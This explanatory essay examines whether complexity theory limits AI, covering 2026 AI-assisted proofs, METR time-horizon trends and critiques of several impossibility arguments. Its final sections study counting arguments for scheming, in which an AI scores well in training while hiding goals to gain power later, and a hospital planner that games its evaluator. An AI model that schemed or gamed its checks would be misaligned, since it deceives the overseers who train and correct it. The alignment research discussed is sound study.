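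A program can still search for a proof instead of a number. "There is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is a Σ1 statement, because a computer can check a proof. Dean and Naibo acknowledged this but thought it would help little in practice, partly because of mathematical induction.

To prove a claim for every positive integer n by induction, one shows that it holds for 1, and that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. Knowing that their sum is some square does not show that adding the next odd number gives another. The induction works only with a stronger claim, that the sum is exactly n², because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². No general procedure limits how complicated the stronger claim may have to be, so a prover needs the right idea to find it.

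### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had compared the theorem with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and run the proof through several independently written checkers.

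*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account of the work, which started from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogous result for number systems built from polynomials. His proof relies on counting repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting and steered the work toward the corresponding setting for the real problem. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of many theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed the chain's length. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

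Dean and Naibo had listed the ways people usually settle old problems, including analogy, methods borrowed from apparently unrelated fields and new abstract theories, and thought automated systems were far from doing the same. The Riemann proof began from an analogy. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's first impression that the proof draws on large parts of modern number theory and geometry. Generating and testing may have played a part, but the candidates came from a model that had learned a great deal of mathematics.

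Some of Dean and Naibo's description still fits. They noted that computer proofs tend to be too long for anyone to read, and written versions of this one ran to more than 250,000 pages. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed every check, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

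An expert also guided the work for months, so the proof does not show that a machine could have done it alone. But Dean and Naibo concluded that AI would not much reduce the difficulty of such problems, with or without a mathematician's help. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. As late as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement their forecast was about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them do not update their forecasts often.

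### Results that no search through cases could settle

Other results from 2026 have different logical forms. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. According to the conjecture, if a map that moves points using polynomials stretches space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. One such map that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute this, and a computer can check it. Dean and Naibo expected computers to handle results of this form.

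In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator here is a linear rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space that stretches none of them by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked whether every operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. In finite-dimensional complex spaces with at least two dimensions, every operator does. According to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), the model constructed an operator that does not, in a five-page paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the formal version passed three proof checkers. Nobody could have confirmed the counterexample by testing cases, because the proof has to rule out infinitely many subspaces.

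The same week, Google DeepMind's agents, working with the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions gives a number system in which whole numbers may factor in more than one way. With √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 that, for each odd prime p, the average number of class group elements that cancel out when p copies are combined is 2 across these number systems.

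Mathematicians had proved this for p = 3 in 1971. For p = 5, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), they had not even shown that the average stays finite. The agents proved that it is 2. Computing more examples could never have settled the question, because the average over any finite number of systems may differ from the limit.

| Statement | Could checking cases prove it? | Could checking cases refute it? | Answer |
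|---|---|---|---|
| Some n forces a one-coloured a² + b² = c² | Yes | No | True (2016) |
| Jacobian conjecture | No | Yes | False (July 2026) |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | Yes | True (November 2026) |
| Every operator has an invariant subspace | No | No | False (December 2026) |
| Cohen–Lenstra average is 2 for p = 5 | No | No | True (December 2026) |

Logical form turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could prove, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases with one argument. It still matters for searches that test cases one by one.

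### What remains of the argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, written in 2025 for the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, Dean and Naibo granted that nothing in principle ruled out "tomorrow's newspaper" reporting an automated solution to a problem of this rank. They also said that enough successes on the questions mathematicians care about could make their argument obsolete. At the time, they knew of no significant open question of the same form as the Riemann hypothesis that automated methods had resolved. They promised a sequel on newer systems and published a short version of the argument, *On open questions, artificial intelligence, and mathematical difficulty*. Both pieces predate the 2026 proofs.

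Their second premise is a set of theorems, and the new proofs do not affect it. No program can correctly determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the possible sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms, so a program searching for a proof or refutation would run forever. Human mathematicians face the same limit.

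Many ordinary questions also remain hard in practice. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent that wrote proofs for Lean to check solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Those figures date from May, and AI has become much better at mathematics since. No one could have predicted from the undecidability theorem which of the Erdős problems the agent would solve, or how many.

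Predicting that would need a measure of difficulty that gives more weight to the problems mathematicians are more likely to pose. Dean and Naibo called this natural case complexity and knew of no systematic attempt to develop it.

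## Claims that complexity theory limits AI

Dean and Naibo wrote only about mathematics. Other writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI as a whole must hit a limit, either because machines would gain little from being smarter or because nobody can feasibly build smarter ones.

### Naam and Myhrvold on diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems until they far surpass people. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's argument at length and rejects it. Naam thought designing minds was probably like simulating molecules, with each improvement taking more work than the last. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when chemists began simulating molecules on computers, yet the simulations are still hard. Even the fastest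 and least accurate methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size.

Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, turned this into a spreadsheet. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumes that a human team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, which then builds the next AI. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, the team's AI takes 2² = 4 units of work. That AI can do twice as much work as the team, or 8 units, so its successor has an intelligence of √8, about 2.8. The table continues the calculation for five generations of AI. In the bottom row, each AI also has twice as much computing power as its designer.

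| Difficulty of building intelligence x | 1st AI | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | None |
| Grows as x² | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Grows as e^x | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Grows as x², computing doubles | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | None |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, but acknowledged that his spreadsheet left out general growth in hardware. The bottom row shows how much that omission matters. Gwern likewise objected that the model fixes the amount of computing power, when a capable AI could get more. How long computing power could keep doubling depends on money, energy and chips, not on complexity theory.

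Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, noted that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He argued that people who work at that boundary therefore "need never fear for lack of work". In the same passage he gave chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes so far. Gwern pointed out that these games are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematicians. The 2026 proofs have since shown that this hardness does not protect mathematicians either.

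### Gwern's reply

Gwern wrote out the steps that would take someone from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will change little:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve tasks only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
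5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. What holds for each AI also holds for all of them together.

The conclusion follows if all six are true, but Gwern thought nearly every one was false or doubtful.

NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard, but Gwern reports that people have solved it for 85,900 cities, which allow about 10^386,500 possible routes. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest by 2007. A delivery company rarely needs a better route than that. In protein folding, Naam's own example, AlphaFold predicts most natural structures well without solving the general problem.

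An engineer can also change the task. A warehouse robot that sees worse than a human worker can still find its way by reading barcodes on the floor. Some hardness results also rest on unproved conjectures, which can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October, although that brought no practical gain.

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two programs can belong to the same class even if one runs a million times faster. The faster program may handle only slightly larger problems, but that small difference can matter a lot. In chess, each extra ply took about six times as much computing, so a machine a thousand times faster could look only about four plies further ahead. When each ply added 200 rating points, those four plies added 800 points, enough to score 99% against the slower machine. Even at 50 points a ply, as in modern programs, they would add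 200 points, enough to score about 75%.

Small advantages also add up. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would lose about one in 500 five-game matches. A Go champion needs more than 15 years of training, but anyone with a trained program can run copies of it on as many computers as they have.

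Complexity theorists can fairly object that some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until a forecast is useless, so perhaps no machine can predict it far ahead. Working out who wins from an arbitrary Go position under perfect play is probably out of reach too. Humans can't do it either, so this limit doesn't stop machines from beating them, but it is a reason not to picture advanced AI as omnipotent. Designing better AI could also be such a problem. If people need decades to build a machine as capable as themselves, that machine might need decades to build a significantly better one.

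Gwern agreed that neither humans nor AI systems are omnipotent but thought an agent could often avoid the hard problem. For example, the documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency tapped cables and planted devices in computers, which let it read messages without breaking the ciphers.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, made a related point about P versus NP, the question of whether a fast general method exists for every problem in NP. Most theorists think the answer is no. Aaronson argued that such a limit would plausibly apply to brains as much as to computers, so it could not show that people have an advantage. He also argued that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect rules of thumb that work better than ours.

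Myhrvold repeats the error people made about games by using theorems about arbitrary problems to predict what machines will do with particular ones. Naam also repeats it by citing the exact versions of protein folding and the travelling salesman problem. But Naam's main claim, that each gain in intelligence will require more effort than the last, does not depend on counting possibilities and may be right. It is a claim about the rate of progress, and only evidence from AI research can settle it. Chess programs passed the best humans despite diminishing returns.

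### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that seemed to put the limit much lower. According to the paper, even an engineer with perfect data and any training method, including ones not yet invented, could not feasibly create human-like AI by training a program on human behaviour.

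The data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation and what a person did in it. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Picking a behaviour at random therefore gives a human-like one with probability |B_s|/|B|. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does slightly better:

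Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if n is 10,000, d is 2, and only one of two possible behaviours is human-like, a program that is right 50.000001% of the time passes. The engineer's probability of success only has to meet the same kind of minimum. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their theorem is that no method can solve it in polynomial time.

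The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide which of two cases holds for random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits, y is a single bit, and one of the cases is guaranteed to hold. In the first case, some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x. In the second, no program of that length is right more often than 50% plus 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n at 10,000 and c at 1/2, that margin is less than 10^-30. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

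Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on the pairs to get a program.
3. Test the program on new pairs.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

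If a perfect program exists, the method will find a program that beats chance after enough attempts. If none exists, no program that short can beat chance by a noticeable margin, so none will pass the test. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and with it every problem in NP, which theorists believe is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs greatly from humans, however impressive it looks. They wrote that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This makes their conclusion hard to check, because they can attribute any apparent success to weak testing.

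### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about pairs that come from human behaviour, but the first step of the reduction gives the learning method whatever pairs come with Perfect-vs-Chance, and these may have nothing to do with people. A method that worked only on human behaviour could fail on those pairs and so would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

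A cipher can produce pairs of this kind. Let x be a 128-bit message and y the first bit of its AES encryption under a fixed secret key. A short program predicts y perfectly, but nobody knows how to find that program from examples. Human behaviour would be as hard to learn only if it were like the output of a cipher, which van Rooij and colleagues did not show.

Guerzhoy also showed that the proof would apply to tasks that machines can already learn. Every step still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels on the ImageNet photographs, yet neural networks have classified those photographs successfully since 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

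Van Rooij had stressed that the theorem covers only data that some program can generate in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replied that this restriction still allows many sources unlike people, including ones that produce strings no human would write.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubted that they can do this in their heads. People usually need pen and paper for a long calculation, and if the training data include the written steps, the calculation may become much easier to learn. If the data leave out the steps, or a secret key the person used, learning may be impossible, but then the result is uninteresting.

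None of this proves that a program can learn human behaviour, as Guerzhoy acknowledged. A proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for real learning methods favouring some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn easily from photographs because their design suits images.

Of these arguments, the one by van Rooij and colleagues repeats the error about games most clearly. They applied a theorem about every possible source of data to one source, which is like judging ordinary chess by the theorem about n × n boards. If NP problems are as hard as theorists believe, the theorem rules out a fast learning method that works on every source of data for which a good program exists, but AI developers don't need such a method.

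### Fixed work per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, based their argument on how much computation a language model does. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, it compares the N tokens it already has with one another, which takes about N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers it keeps for each token. The number of operations does not depend on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka measured a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input.

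They inferred that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more work than this. According to their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task whose difficulty grows at least as fast as n³, where n is less than N, a model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". In their proof they cite the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one.

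That theorem does not show that a particular task is one of those problems, and neither do the examples. One example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ steps by the usual method and fewer by methods known since 1969. The two matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least about 2n² tokens, and processing it once takes about (2n²)² × d = 4n⁴d operations, which is more than n³. The claimed shortage of computing therefore does not exist in this example, although doing enough arithmetic doesn't guarantee the right answer.

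A model can also do more work by writing more. Another of the examples is to list every string of length k made from two tokens. For k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens. The model does a full round of computation for each token, so its total work grows with the length of the list.

The same applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. These steps let a model solve problems that need more work than one round of computing provides, and *State over Tokens* (2025) describes them as the only thing that carries over from one round to the next. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what such steps add in theory to transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models.

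| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What the idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what a circuit of fixed depth can, with gates that take majority votes |
| About log n | No more than that |
| A polynomial number | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

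These results show only that suitable weights exist for idealised networks, some of which use a simplified attention mechanism. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), caution that their results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. In practice the chain of thought may contain mistakes, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) adds that later steps may ignore earlier ones.

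Sikka and Sikka briefly considered reasoning models and did not believe they escape the limit, partly because each step still does the same fixed amount of computation. An ordinary processor also does a fixed amount of work in each cycle, and it handles long calculations by running for more cycles.

Their other reason was that models can use far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a real constraint. They cite experiments at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With n discs the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so a full written solution for 20 discs lists at least 1,048,575 moves. But a model can write and run a program of about ten lines that prints the moves. Sikka and Sikka accept that systems combining several models, or models and other tools, can do more than one model alone,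 but their theorem also covers agents, many of which can run programs.

They also argued that models cannot check one another's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. Their example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with the roughly 10^17 others. They did not allow the checker to use bounds or shortcuts, but a method from 1962 makes the task easy. It stores the shortest way to visit each subset of the cities, as a transposition table stores chess positions, and needs only about 4 × 10^8 steps. For many other tasks, such as proving a theorem in Lean, checking is easier than solving.

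The route example makes the same mistake as the forecasts about chess and Go, because it assumes that one must examine every possibility. The main argument makes a different mistake by treating the limit on one step as a limit on the whole process. That argument does hold where a model must answer immediately, and some tasks are still too long for any budget of tokens or computer time.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

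Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with general intelligence like a human's, is impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they reason that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system such as a person in a social and natural environment. They emphasise that their argument is not about speed or hardware, since more computing does not help without a model to run.

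Their formal argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, each with probability one half. On average the money grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. If many people each started with $100 and played 100 rounds, they would end with about $13,000 on average, while the typical player would end with 52 cents.

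They connect this to machine learning through the assumption that the cases a program meets later come from the same source as its training examples. If the source keeps changing, good results in training do not guarantee good results later. They hold that human life always changes in this way.

This argument is about whether the training data resemble the cases a program will meet, so unlike the size argument it does not depend on counting anything. That resemblance is one of the four conditions under which learning can get around size. Programs do fail when it is missing, as KataGo did when its opponents built rings of stones it had rarely seen.

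But a learner can succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from the past in a changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to such processes without preparation. So the changes alone do not stop every learner. Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that no machine could do what the brain does. They argue that nobody can model the whole brain mathematically. A simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. But AI developers do not have to simulate a brain, just as chess programmers did not have to reproduce the human skill that Dreyfus described.

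Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence of AI progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored almost 80%. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test when it came out, partly because its tasks were harder. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that this proves their case. They write that a flawed test cannot show whether a capability is present.

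But Landgrebe and Smith do predict that machines will fail tests that developers keep renewing and hold back from training, because they think machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training data. Six weeks after the paper's date, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no training data could have contained. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a workplace, and they do distinguish systems that equations can describe from complex ones. That answer would defend their argument about complex systems but not their prediction about new sequences of tokens.

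### What measured trends show about a ceiling

Some of these claims can be checked against measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Models are typically several times faster than these professionals on the tasks they complete.

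In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

METR's results are strong evidence against any ceiling below the present level. If a fixed amount of work per token prevented agents from doing complex tasks, they could not complete work that takes a professional several days. The results are less relevant to the other arguments. METR records whether a model completes a task, while van Rooij and colleagues were writing about whether it behaves like a person. Software tasks with checkable answers also differ from the open-ended situations that interest Landgrebe and Smith.

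The measurements also become less certain as models improve, because there are few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If a model succeeds on half of 31 independent tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is still about 9 percentage points.

A steady trend also gives little information about a ceiling far above it. Suppose time horizons follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve that levels off at 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 27 hours, 1% of the ceiling, the doubling time would be 3.64 months instead of 3.60, a difference too small to measure. The slowdown would become obvious only when the horizon was within a few doublings of the limit.

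Nor does a flat stretch prove that there is a ceiling, since Go programs stalled against professionals for three years before AlphaGo.

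## The argument that most possible goals are misaligned

People also use size arguments to predict what AI systems will try to do. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. A misaligned system pursues other goals, though it may be just as capable. Some writers reason that the goals humans could live with are a tiny part of all possible goals, so training will almost certainly produce a system with some other goal. This is a counting argument, which uses the share of possible goals or programs that have a property to infer how likely training is to produce one.

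### From the space of minds to a red barn

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Smarter minds that we would still recognise as people surround the dot, followed by whatever those might grow into, and then everything else, including AIs stranger than any of these. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

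The essay also puts the number of minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer at about 2^1,000,000,000,000, which is a 1 followed by some 300 billion zeros. Yudkowsky used the number to warn against generalising, because a claim about all minds has that many chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true. The count doesn't show which minds people will build.

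*Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that getting human values almost right could be almost as bad as getting them completely wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, which might replay one excellent experience forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of discovery without ever discovering anything. Yudkowsky thought that some omissions would do less harm, but that several others would each be enough to make the future worthless.

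This argument depends more on how reliably training gets each essential part of human values right than on how many wrong goals there are. Suppose there are 20 such parts. If training gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. At 99% per part, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. A system that learned all the parts from the same human writing might tend to get them right or wrong together. If it always did, 90% per part would mean 90% overall.

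In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that an AI might not end up with the goal its developers had in mind because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, or, more likely, to have a mixture of many such drives. All of these lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings.

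Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but did not make them want as many as possible. In an informal online poll, they asked people whether they would pay $1 to have a million children born the next year each carry one of their chromosomes. Genetically, that is worth about 21,700 children, but only 51% of about 1,500 respondents said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously.

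The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book supports its central claim with this analogy instead of evidence and offers no theory that data could refute. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith also pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make it their goal. A language model trained on human writing already represents ideas such as goodness and honesty, and further training can draw on them.

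### Carlsmith's counting argument

Joe Carlsmith's version of the counting argument concerns scheming, an especially dangerous kind of misalignment. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that is scored in training. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It could value coins, something that nearly always accompanies coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal. A model that valued paperclips might work out that the developers would change its goal if it scored poorly, but that it could make paperclips later if it scored well, so it would collect the coins. The same reasoning would apply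 if it valued staples or happiness.

In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well. The strict counting argument is that, other things being equal, training will therefore produce a schemer. This assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any model that scores well, and Carlsmith was not convinced. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Similarly, the fact that most arrangements of car parts aren't cars doesn't mean that cars are hard to build.

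Carlsmith imagined 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal to show how quickly selection can overcome a numerical advantage. If each training step can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps only help if something in training favours the non-schemers. A schemer that collects every coin gets the same reward as a model that values coins, so reward alone cannot separate them.

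A weaker version, the hazy counting argument, persuaded Carlsmith. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training would avoid it. He admitted that this is not especially principled. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks. A strict count with a ratio like 2^100 would have put the chance near 100%.

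### The reply by Belrose and Pope

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which includes a parody with the same structure. In the parody, a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only fits its training examples can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more networks that fail on new inputs, so training should produce one of those.

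Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. Almost all of them are useless on the other problems, like the functions in the earlier 10-bit example, but the trained network could add.

Networks can represent functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples held out of training. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training passes near many networks that generalise badly without ending up at one.

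Belrose and Pope also criticised the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour some of them. The rule works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. If every orientation in which a die could come to rest were equally likely, dice would usually balance on an edge or a corner.

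A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If we draw a straight line at random between two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If one picks the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If one picks a random radius and then a random point on it as the middle of the line, it is 1/2.
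- If one picks the middle at random from anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4.

Each method weights everything on its list equally, but the lists differ. The share of possible goals that are friendly to humans likewise depends on how one lists the goals.

Belrose and Pope doubt that such a list of possible goals exists. In the counting argument, an AI has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with coins or paperclips while leaving the rest of the AI unchanged. Belrose and Pope instead expect training to produce many habits that depend on context, and they see the "goal" as a human summary of the resulting behaviour. On that view, one would predict an AI's goals by looking at the behaviour in its training data.

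Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many surgery plans, and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to end in a lawsuit. They argue that generating more plans would lead the system to find ones that fool the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than to blackmail the hospital. The system would still be misaligned, since nobody would get the surgery, even though it would not be plotting against anyone.

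They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. Gyges is harsher in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likening these arguments to those of creationists who calculate that almost no possible protein works and conclude that evolution could not have found one.

Belrose and Pope thought their parody refuted the hazy argument too. Carlsmith accepted that the hazy argument would have given substantial weight to networks that memorise, but he did not think its failure there settled the question about schemers. The fact that training avoids one common kind of failure is evidence about what kinds of network it tends to produce, but someone still has to show that the same tendency excludes schemers.

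### Weighting goals by simplicity

The parody is based on counting functions, and its critics replied that one should count the networks or programs that compute them. In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes argued that the counting argument still holds if one does this.

Suppose, for example, that programs are 1,000 bits long and the rule for addition takes 200 bits. The other 800 bits can be anything, so 2^800 programs contain the rule. A program that memorises the training problems might need 600 bits to store the answers and look them up, which leaves 400 free bits and 2^400 programs. Some of the free bits may determine its answers to new problems, so the memorising programs compute many different functions, but the programs containing the rule still outnumber them by a factor of 2^400. Counting programs therefore favours simple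 rules, as random weights did in the experiments with small networks.

But a wrong goal can be as simple as the right one. Carlsmith imagined a model with 2^50 concepts, any of which could become its goal, and noted that 50 bits are enough to pick one out. If every concept takes 50 bits, a preference for simplicity gives the intended goal the same weight as each of the roughly 10^15 others. That preference penalises a memorising network because it must store its training answers. A schemer doesn't need to store them, because it can work out each good answer from its own goal.

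Byrnes concluded that every goal fits the training data of an AI capable enough to scheme. He agreed that if scheming were unlikely for other reasons, counting goals would provide negligible evidence of danger.

The figure of 50 bits per concept is also based on the principle of indifference, applied here to concepts. Carlsmith doubted that a model trained on gold coins would maximise hydrogen just because hydrogen is a simple idea. Training may more easily turn a concept into a goal if that concept matters during training. That would make the model more likely to learn the intended goal, but also more likely to pursue the reward itself, which matters in every episode.

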